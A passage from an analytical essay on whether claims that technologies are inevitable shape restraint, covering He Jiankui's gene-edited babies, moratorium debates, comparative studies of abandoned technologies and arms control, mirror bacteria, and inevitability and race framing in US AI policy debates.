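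The experiment met almost none of the Academies' conditions. His team washed the husbands' sperm, which was enough to keep HIV from the children. He told Marchione, an Associated Press reporter, that one twin had changes in both copies of the gene and the other in only one, so the second twin could still catch HIV. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither girl had the natural 32-letter deletion he was trying to reproduce. Scientists who examined his data for the Associated Press thought that at least one twin was a patchwork of differently edited cells.

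Yet he seems to have believed, or at least wanted others to believe, that he had followed the rules. On the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the 2017 committee, asked him whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied, according to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019).

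In the transcript of his Hong Kong session published in *China's 'Dr Frankenstein' Responds to Questions* (Pang, 2018), He Jiankui never argued, as Richard Seed had, that someone else would have done it. When a questioner asked why he had crossed a known red line in secret, he listed the meetings he had spoken at and the experts he had consulted. Asked whether he had expected the uproar, he said that surveys and a British ethics statement had suggested that most people supported editing as treatment, including to prevent HIV. To Marchione he spoke of a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example".

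He came closest to claiming inevitability at a scientific meeting in July 2017, when he told the audience, "Gene editing for human germline is going to happen in the near future." From this he concluded that everyone should go slowly, because one failure might kill the field. He didn't mention that he had already begun enrolling couples.

### Ambition, money and weak oversight

Ambition explains He Jiankui's conduct better than a rival claim does. In his application to the hospital, he predicted the greatest achievement since IVF and mentioned that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. According to Chen and colleagues, he had already boasted on state television of a machine that shocked the world, and the Chinese government wanted to overtake the West in biotechnology. The *People's Daily* website first celebrated the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began.

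He Jiankui may have learned from American scientists that pioneers break rules. *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (Hurlbut, 2021) traces his plans partly to stories about how heroes make science progress, including a remark by a senior American at a closed meeting in Berkeley in January 2017. Such stories had a basis in history. *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (AP, 2018) recalls that critics denounced Robert Edwards when he announced the first IVF baby in 1978, and that he later won the Nobel Prize.

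Wanting to be first presupposes that others might get there, so he probably did believe he had rivals. That belief would have given him a reason to hurry, but he would still have needed a reason to want to be first. Someone who only thinks that editing is coming anyway can leave it to others.

Money made the experiment possible. He had arrived in Shenzhen with a reported $6 million in public start-up funding. He said in Hong Kong that he had paid the patients' medical costs himself and used university funds for some of the sequencing. Profit was a weaker motive at first. Ryan Ferrell, who handled his publicity, told Cohen that He thought embryo editing would harm He's main company. But by August 2017, He was asking about investors for a new business in "genetic medical tourism".

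Chinese rules did little to prevent the experiment. Ministry guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they weren't legally binding. The Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong thought the experiment had broken the rules on reproductive medicine, but he said in *Worries, questions grow on claim of gene-edited babies* that "there's no penalty". Official investigators said the team had forged ethics papers and sent other people to have their blood tested in place of the husbands. The hospital denied that its ethics committee had ever met about the experiment, although the committee's head had told Marchione, "We think this is ethical."

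The belief that edited children were inevitable had a clearer effect on people around him. Ferrell counted about sixty outsiders who knew or suspected what was happening. One of them, the biotechnology consultant Steve Lombardi, thought CRISPR was too crude to use safely on embryos, but he also thought germline editing was bound to come, and he approached several potential investors. Ferrell had misgivings but took the job, reasoning that with a pregnancy under way it would be an enormous story "no matter what I did". He was right, since refusing could not have undone the pregnancy. Lombardi could not justify his help the same way, because the first transfer of an edited embryo was still months away.

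Others objected, but only in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent more than half an hour in early 2018 telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, then assumed he had dissuaded him. Porteus told AP that he could have "raised a hue and cry". When Xconomy asked him, in *JK Told Me He Was Planning This*, whether he had thought a gene-edited human was inevitable, he described what he had expected "when it occurred".

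Critics also blame the 2017 committee. *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?* (Dickenson and Darnovsky, 2019) suggests that the words of leading American and British scientists led He Jiankui to expect a welcome. Charo replied by asking whether anyone could truly believe that he would have held back if the committee had advocated a moratorium. She is probably right about him, given how many rules he is supposed to have evaded. A plain prohibition might have had more effect on his confidants. His former adviser Stephen Quake, for example, urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory channels, and that advice makes sense only if those channels could have approved the experiment.

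### Prison and a new crime

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law had no crime that fitted the experiment better. The government then created one, which addresses Qiu's complaint. Since March 2021 anyone in China who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines against clinical research on heritable editing.

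After his release, he told NPR (2023), "I did it too quickly," but wouldn't explain what he meant. He has since resumed editing embryos in the laboratory and, in an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, predicted that "society will eventually accept it."

### The moratorium proposed in 2019

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but again declined to call for a ban. They proposed instead that scientists define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others from seven countries replied in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier but not Jennifer Doudna, with whom she later shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

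"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (Nature, 2019) proposed that governments voluntarily promise, without a treaty, to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and established that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

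Some opponents thought a moratorium would be unworkable, because no international body could enforce it and someone determined enough would ignore it. According to AP, scientists said there was no certain way to stop a person intent on altering DNA. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that journals could still refuse to publish such a person's work, employers could refuse to hire them, and funders could withhold money. These sanctions would deter an ambitious academic more than a private clinic whose patients pay in cash.

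Others thought a moratorium too rigid. David Baltimore, who chaired both summits, said in April 2019 that "to make rules is probably not a good idea" (quoted in Hurlbut 2019). That objection is surprisingly broad, since the proposal would have let each country decide for itself after five years. The law professor Kerry Macintosh later made a better version of it. She argued that people favour the status quo and dwell on bad news, and that a moratorium would entrench both biases, making it hard ever to reach the consensus needed to lift it (BioEdge 2025). The experiments on policies that people accept once they take effect give this some support. But the preference for the status quo would also protect heritable editing once clinics offered it, so it is not obviously a reason to begin.

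Governments never adopted the moratorium as such, but scientific bodies continued to advise restraint without calling it a moratorium. In 2020 an international commission said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise edits reliably, and that the first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases in couples with few or no other options. A third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

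### Whether edited children are inevitable

The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who signed the call in *Nature*, argued at length for leaving the question open in her 2019 book *Altered Inheritance*. She argues that the human genome belongs to everyone, so scientists can't decide alone how to change it, and that people should first ask what kind of world they want and whether heritable editing would help create it. She calls for "slow science" to give them time to do this. A person who declares the technology inevitable skips these questions and leaves the public to discuss only the safeguards.

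Baylis sets a demanding standard, broad societal consensus. Greely (2019), *CRISPR'd Babies*, had accused He Jiankui of violating "a strong global consensus". In *Human Genome Editing*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked what consensus the critics meant. If she was right to doubt that one existed, those who favour restraint had been relying on an agreement that nobody had established.

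Doudna put the opposing view most starkly, telling Cohen that the decision was made in 2015, when somebody first used CRISPR on human embryos, and that the remaining question was how edited children would come about. Benjamin Hurlbut, a critic of the field, agrees that developing such a technique is a short step from producing children with it. But laboratories have edited human embryos for more than eleven years, and only one team is known to have produced children from them.

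IVF is a more persuasive precedent, since many people once condemned it and it has since produced millions of children. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, defended the aim of protecting children from HIV as "justifiable" but criticised how the experiment was done. IVF, however, gave infertile couples something they could not get any other way. Greely argues in his 2021 book *CRISPR People* that heritable editing is not inherently wrong, but that few couples will have a good reason to use it because embryo testing already serves nearly all of them. If he is right, heritable editing could become legal somewhere and remain rare.

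### Companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 Lanphier's former association and two societies of gene-therapy scientists called for a ten-year global moratorium. ISCT (2025), the statement from one of the three, argues that evidence of heritable editing's safety is lacking, that few cases need it while other therapies are improving, and that there is no ethical agreement on it. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. These groups also have a commercial reason for restraint, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited.

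That summer the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had been married to He Jiankui, announced Manhattan Project, the first company openly planning to make gene-edited babies. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," she told NPR (2025). The phrase suggests that somebody would otherwise do it in secret, so it is a mild version of the argument that a careful developer should go first. She left the company after disagreements with her co-founder and by March 2026 had started another, Origin Genomics, in New York. The headline of Kleeman's (2026) profile of her in The Guardian that May began, "There is no way to stop this".

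Her main justification is medical. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), she says that her company will edit only for severe, well-understood diseases. Asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she replied, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that." A competitor, Preventive, which raised about $30 million in 2025, also gives a medical justification. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes a statement by its founder, Lucas Harrington, who argued that treating an adult usually can't reverse damage already done, and that editing embryos could be one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". Neither argument depends on what a rival might do, and both leave open how many families would gain more from editing their embryos than from testing them.

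The technical case for waiting has weakened a little. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, avoided the widespread chromosome damage that earlier CRISPR experiments had caused in embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* stresses the problems that remained, including edits in the wrong place and mosaicism. The centre campaigns against heritable editing, but researchers have been trying to solve both problems since 2015. The article also reports that Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening, plans to fund the next phase of Egli's work.

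### Whether restraint is holding

In the eight years since the Hong Kong summit, no births of gene-edited children have come to light beyond the three from He Jiankui's experiment, although a clinic could probably hide one. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. His case shows that someone else was willing to follow He, but also that a government could make him wait.

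The law has mostly become stricter. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing and none permits it, according to The Guardian. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. Japanese officials had begun work on such rules years before the new companies existed. But the companies did prompt a response from the three gene-therapy groups, which repeated their call for a moratorium in November 2025. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cites news of commercial efforts and rejects the claim that "the technology is ready".

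The rules look most likely to loosen in the United States. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for IVF could lead to a change, but making gene-edited babies was still illegal there when Stein reported on Origin Genomics in late September 2026. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients obtain some treatments without full federal approval. It is far from clear that a state law could override the rule that Congress keeps renewing.

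Public opposition may not be a lasting barrier either. In a 2026 Ipsos poll in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, more people supported than opposed editing embryos to prevent a severe disease in a child, and even to prevent a manageable condition such as asthma. The questions mentioned no risks, so they probably overstate support. The Guardian concluded that the ban should stay for now on grounds of safety alone, but that this argument "may not always hold". The Center for Genetics and Society replied that most prohibitions do not rest on safety alone. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) proposes a temporary moratorium, set for ten years at a time. Its supporters would have to justify it again each decade, and would need reasons other than safety if editing had become safe by then.

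## Comparisons across many cases of restraint

Five other histories might support different lessons from the five above. Some researchers have tried to address this problem by collecting many more cases. Their lists contain far more abandoned technologies than most people could name, but it is harder to tell from them why people held back, or how often.

### Maas's paths untaken

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas described the longest of these lists in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The list held about 160 candidate cases, and Maas wrote on an online forum that many still needed much more investigation.

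Some of his cases are technologies that arrived late. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. The Tokugawa shoguns suppressed firearms in Japan for about 250 years. Political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This belief had the opposite effect to a claim of inevitability, because it discouraged people from developing the technology.

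In other cases, people considered a technology and then dropped it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. Maas also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or began. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly 22 to 29 of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

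The nuclear figure is more informative than the other entries because it includes the programmes that succeeded, so it gives a rate. But the rate is for individual countries, and the bomb existed throughout. It also counts a government that only considered building a bomb the same as Sweden, which spent years preparing to build one.

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it was. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but a technology that nobody built gets little or no mention in the records. Historians who find such a case may assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. In *No True Scotland*, on his newsletter criticalmaas, he illustrates the loss of records with the huge wooden towers near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them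 down, and little evidence remains that anyone could build them.

He is probably right that the record is incomplete, but the missing evidence doesn't all favour restraint. Governments also hide violations, so a historian writing in 1985 would have wrongly counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Many of the forgotten ideas must have been bad ones that people dropped without any need for restraint.

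### Cost and feasibility

Electric cars show how hard it can be to separate the reasons for a technology's decline. In the 1900s they had about as much of the American market as petrol cars, but they then declined. Maas attributes this to culture, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. One reader objected that batteries were too weak until recently, noting that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that the two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking. Range still seems the better explanation, because a car that cannot go far is hard to sell.

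Other entries have similar problems. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty on weather modification opened for signature. He also lists Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States did launch the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary.

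Maas acknowledges much of this. He writes that some governments stopped because they thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate another, and others because of instability or bureaucratic quarrels. He finds a real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Those few are enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can, but they are far fewer than 160. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle, so it is not an example of restraint, though it does suggest that the timing of inventions is less fixed than determinists assume.

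Another reader observed that many of the entries concern one or two countries. Few people doubt that a government can delay a technology at home. Showing that restraint delayed it everywhere would require following each technology across all the countries able to build it, which Maas's essay does not do.

### Valuable technologies that people resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects a narrower set of cases, in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. That definition should exclude most technologies that were abandoned because they were too expensive. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching existing work, then studied the promising ones in detail.

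AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases and a larger number of plausible ones, such as airships and fracking, that nobody on the project had examined. Jeffrey Heninger researched the three cases, and his colleague Korzekwa (2023) summarises them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

The first case is geoengineering, here spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, which is true partly because they have stopped the experiments. The second case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and Korzekwa estimates that safety regulation made American plants ten times as expensive to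 build. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply about 56 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts, but the share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. The third case is deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines. Drug companies did not run such trials, which might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives.

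Korzekwa concludes that social norms can strongly discourage people from pursuing a technology, especially when enforceable regulation supports the norms. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but hardly ever for blocking something useful. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. For example, when utilities build few reactors, engineers learn little about building them cheaply, which makes the next reactor harder to justify.

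Korzekwa's main doubt is whether the people making the decisions stood to gain as much as society did. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but a manufacturer that could sell every dose anyway would have gained much less. He can't say whether the temptation in these cases was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was the smaller figure, people were resisting a weaker incentive. The project also searched only for temptations that people resisted, so it doesn't estimate how often similar norms fail. A successful restriction can also be unwise, and Korzekwa himself thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken".

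### Forty-four attempts at arms control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers only weapons, but it includes failures. Its table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth judge that six failed, three were short-lived and three later collapsed, and they don't know what became of three ancient rules. They rate the other 29, about two thirds of the total, as at least partly successful.

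The failures include attempts to restrain some of the most important weapons of the twentieth century. Treaties in the 1930s required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines had no room for the crew and were vulnerable on the surface, and governments abandoned the rule once war began. A 1907 agreement against bombing undefended cities also failed. Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, but German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated in kind, and the restraint ended. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas, but in 1915 the German army released gas from canisters instead.

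Scharre and Lamberth argue that these results depend on how much governments want a limit and how practical it is. A weapon's military value matters most, and governments weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems. A limit is more practical when it is simple, when armies can obey it in battle, when each side can see what the other is doing, and when few countries need to agree. A simple rule such as "no gas" is easier to follow than a list of permitted targets. In wartime, fear that the enemy will respond in kind restrains governments more than the law does.

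Their table gives this account some support. Of the three measures it lists as regulating how armies may use a weapon, two failed and the third had mixed success. Of the seven measures without legal force, six had at least some success, which fits their view that legal status matters little. The seventh was a proposed ban on submarines that governments never ratified. But an informal understanding that failed would seldom leave enough of a record for anyone to list it.

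The theory that armies give up weapons with little military value is harder to test, because the table records each measure's type, legal status and motive but not how useful the weapon was. If a researcher judges usefulness after seeing whether armies gave a weapon up, the theory can hardly be proved wrong. Scharre and Lamberth do offer one case against its simple version. Poison gas gives an army a real advantage by forcing enemy soldiers to fight in masks, yet most armies have stopped using it.

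The two-thirds figure also needs to be read with care. The 44 entries are not independent, because several concern poison and gas and several others concern nuclear weapons. The table lists the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous given the size of the Soviet programme. Some ratings are out of date. The limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, listed as a success, have expired, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Above all, the table covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that arms control is the exception, and that countries usually compete without it.

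### What a fair comparison would need

The choice of cases can determine whether a comparison finds that restraint works. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman looks mainly at general-purpose technologies, such as the printing press, and concludes that "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually had to adopt what they had refused. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) replies that 300 years is a long time, and looks at technologies that attracted protest movements. He finds that protesters often made a difference. For example, he estimates that they raised the chance that Harvard would cancel a geoengineering experiment by 30 to 60 percentage points. He and Suleyman may both be right about the technologies they chose, but Harrison's numbers are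 best read as informed guesses, because he spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in protests against AI, both of which he discloses.

None of these researchers set out to measure the effect of inevitability claims. Doing so would require comparing how often people made the claim about Maas's 160 technologies with how often they made it about technologies that went ahead. If people had called half of each group inevitable, the claim would have no apparent connection with the outcome. If they had called half of Maas's technologies inevitable but 90 per cent of those that went ahead, the claim would be associated with development but might not have caused it, since investment can also prompt the claim.

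A better study would start from proposals instead of outcomes. A researcher could choose a set of legislatures, collect every proposal to ban or delay a technology that came before them over fifty years, record who called the technology unstoppable before the vote, and compare proposals about technologies of similar cost, difficulty and value. No such study appears to exist. The work would be slow, and matching the technologies would take a lot of judgment, but the legislative records are mostly public.

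### The five cases side by side

The table lists the cases from the earlier sections. Nuclear weapons have two rows because the hydrogen bomb decision and the test ban had such different outcomes.

| Case | Kind of claim | Who made it | Outcome | Strongest other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1950** | Rival claim | Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strauss, McMahon | The United States built it | Truman had probably already decided |
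| **Nuclear tests and the spread of weapons, 1960s** | Conditional warning | Snow, Kennedy | A partial test ban, then a treaty against the spread of weapons | Fear of fallout; American promises of protection |
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Mild rival claim, that the country had to match Soviet weapons | The Pentagon | The United States gave them up; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | The weapons were of little use to a nuclear power |
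| **Supersonic airliner, 1971** | Flat and rival claims | Halaby, Nixon | Congress stopped paying for it | Cost, noise and weak demand |
| **Human reproductive cloning, from 1997** | Flat and rival claims | Seed, Silver, *WIRED* | National bans but no UN treaty; no confirmed cloned child | Cloning was difficult and few people wanted it |
| **Heritable genome editing, from 2015** | Mostly flat claims | Doudna, Lombardi, He Jiankui | Three known children from one experiment; wide prohibition | He's ambition explains the births; embryo testing limits demand |

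Claims that a rival would build the technology anyway seem to have mattered most when decision-makers thought that holding back alone would be a disaster, as with the hydrogen bomb. Less was at stake with biological weapons and the airliner, and accurate predictions about foreign rivals were not enough to prevent restraint. Flat claims that a technology was unstoppable had little visible effect on official decisions, though they may have made it easier for individuals such as Lombardi to help. Announcements by named people with a plan and a date, like those of the would-be cloners, tended to hasten restrictions.

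This pattern agrees with the game theory, but five cases can't establish it. Only with the hydrogen bomb did a claim about a rival clearly accompany a decision to build, and if Truman had already made up his mind, none of the five clearly shows such a claim succeeding. There are also more possible causes than cases. The hydrogen bomb differed from the airliner in the danger of falling behind, but also in secrecy, military value and the number of people who had a vote. The selection is lopsided too, because it includes only technologies that people seriously tried to restrain and leaves out the many that spread while hardly anyone objected.

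### Mirror bacteria

Another drawback is that whoever chose the cases so far knew how they all ended. One effort at restraint is still under way, so its outcome can't influence how anyone describes the arguments people are making now.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each of their main building blocks. Their DNA, for instance, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that creating one might be catastrophic. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with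 little to stop it.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) described the scientists' article as a call for a moratorium and a public discussion. According to slides on the US National Academies website, the group's position is that nobody should create mirror bacteria given current understanding, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. The proposal is narrow, like the ban on blinding lasers, and drug researchers would give up little under it. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that some who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

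*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that no mirror organism existed in November 2026 and that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. Accounts differ on whether anyone is still trying. Researchers writing in Think Global Health believed that all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, and Ireland knew of no active project in July 2026. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. These accounts may be compatible if the early work and the stated aims date from before the warning.

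Restraint on mirror life is still voluntary. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work aimed at making mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

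Researchers agree much less about where to stop. The hardest question concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for new drugs, but building one would also be one of the main steps towards a mirror cell. At a meeting in Geneva in 2026, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a science diplomacy foundation, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Scharre and Lamberth's history of simple bans supports his view, provided that scientists can agree on a line that comes early enough.

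Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Truman received the opposite advice, but theirs makes sense if the organism would endanger its makers as much as anyone else, because a country would then gain nothing by building one to match a rival. The danger comes from people who don't believe the warning, or who think they could control the organism or use it as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues also want the United States to work with China in particular, and to avoid statements that could start a competition.

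It is too early to call any of this a success. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so scientists are giving up something they do not have, and few companies stand to lose money. The restraint will be tested if progress on synthetic cells and mirror molecules makes the last steps cheap. It would then have to be nearly perfect because, as Kalra and colleagues warn, containment may become impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

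## Inevitability claims in AI policy debates

AI companies already have products, customers and investors, unlike the scientists who have renounced mirror bacteria. People who propose slowing these companies down are soon told that it can't be done. Some heads of AI companies have said this themselves, but in 2026 several of them began asking for a slower pace.

### The genie in the Senate

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach reviewed about 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages by theme. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies advance American values by building it.

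William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train advanced AI models, told senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He argued that anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, also said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally's argument is good for software that already exists, as the American government found when it tried to contain encryption. It is weaker for future models, because training the most advanced ones takes huge numbers of chips, which can't be sent electronically.

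Leach argues that Sam Altman of OpenAI assumed in his testimony that AI was inevitable, though Altman never called it that. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but did not include the option of not building it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, predicted that a pause would not happen. He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses that day, computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

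Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI, and that the industry shaped how senators understood the technology. Her evidence can't establish either point, because she coded the testimony alone, chose representative statements without counting how common they were, and had no record of what the senators believed beforehand. She also writes as a committed critic of the industry who holds that AI models copy and do not learn. The size of the industry's presence is uncertain too, since she puts it at ten of 16 participants but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses.

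The order of events also fits poorly with her account. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally. The comparison to a gold rush without sheriffs also supports regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal, despite his doubts about a pause, joined the Republican senator Josh Hawley in proposing an independent body that would license advanced AI models. This was a fairly strong restriction, although Congress never enacted it. The hearings do show a senator with real influence over AI law dismissing a pause on the grounds that it would not happen, without discussing whether it would be a good idea.

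Leach also found it contradictory that witnesses described AI as both inevitable and so fragile that heavy regulation would stunt it. A witness could avoid the contradiction by saying that AI will arrive whatever the United States does, but that American leadership in it might not last. Several came close to saying this, including Dally, who wanted senators to weigh safety concerns against preserving the American lead.

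### Race framing as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds it in both governments and companies. Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI told the U.S. government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition. The formal title of the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* begins "Winning the Race".

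Google's remark is almost the opposite of a flat claim of inevitability, since it treats the winner as undecided. People who use race framing assume that the rival will keep going, and they use that assumption to argue against safety rules as well as against a halt.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only on three assumptions, all of which he rejects. The first is that moving faster creates a lasting lead, to which he replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The third is that racing makes a country safer. He thinks an unregulated race would spread the ability to make biological weapons and end with systems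 that nobody controls.

The shrinking gap is his best evidence, but an opponent can use it too. If China is only months behind, a lead is hard to keep, but a country that slowed down for a year might also lose its lead. Which point matters more depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead, and that may be a great deal if AI is by then designing its own successors. The comparison with cars works for rules about testing or labelling, but it is little help in judging a limit on how capable AI may become, because that limit would restrict what companies are competing to improve.

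Abiri accepts that AI poses real challenges to national security, and a defender of race framing can fairly say that the competition with China is real. But how far apart the two countries are depends on what is measured. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that China was several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he was right, the United States had more time than the models' test scores suggested, as long as it did not sell China the chips.

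Race framing was tested in 2025, when supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The House passed the ban in May as part of a large budget bill, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members the warning persuaded. In July, the Senate voted on the provision separately and removed it, 99 to 1. Senators had other reasons to oppose it, such as protecting children and the powers of the states, but the warning about China did not outweigh them.

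### What company leaders have said about stopping

Amodei has written more about stopping AI than the head of any other large AI company, so changes in his position are the easiest to follow. He published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026) found the essay's remedies more interesting than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

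In that essay Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. The recipe was simple, he wrote, so if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. This combines a flat claim with a rival claim. But he allowed one exception, that democracies could go a little more slowly if they denied their rivals chips. This is a large concession, because it means a government can weaken the rival claim by restricting what the rival needs.

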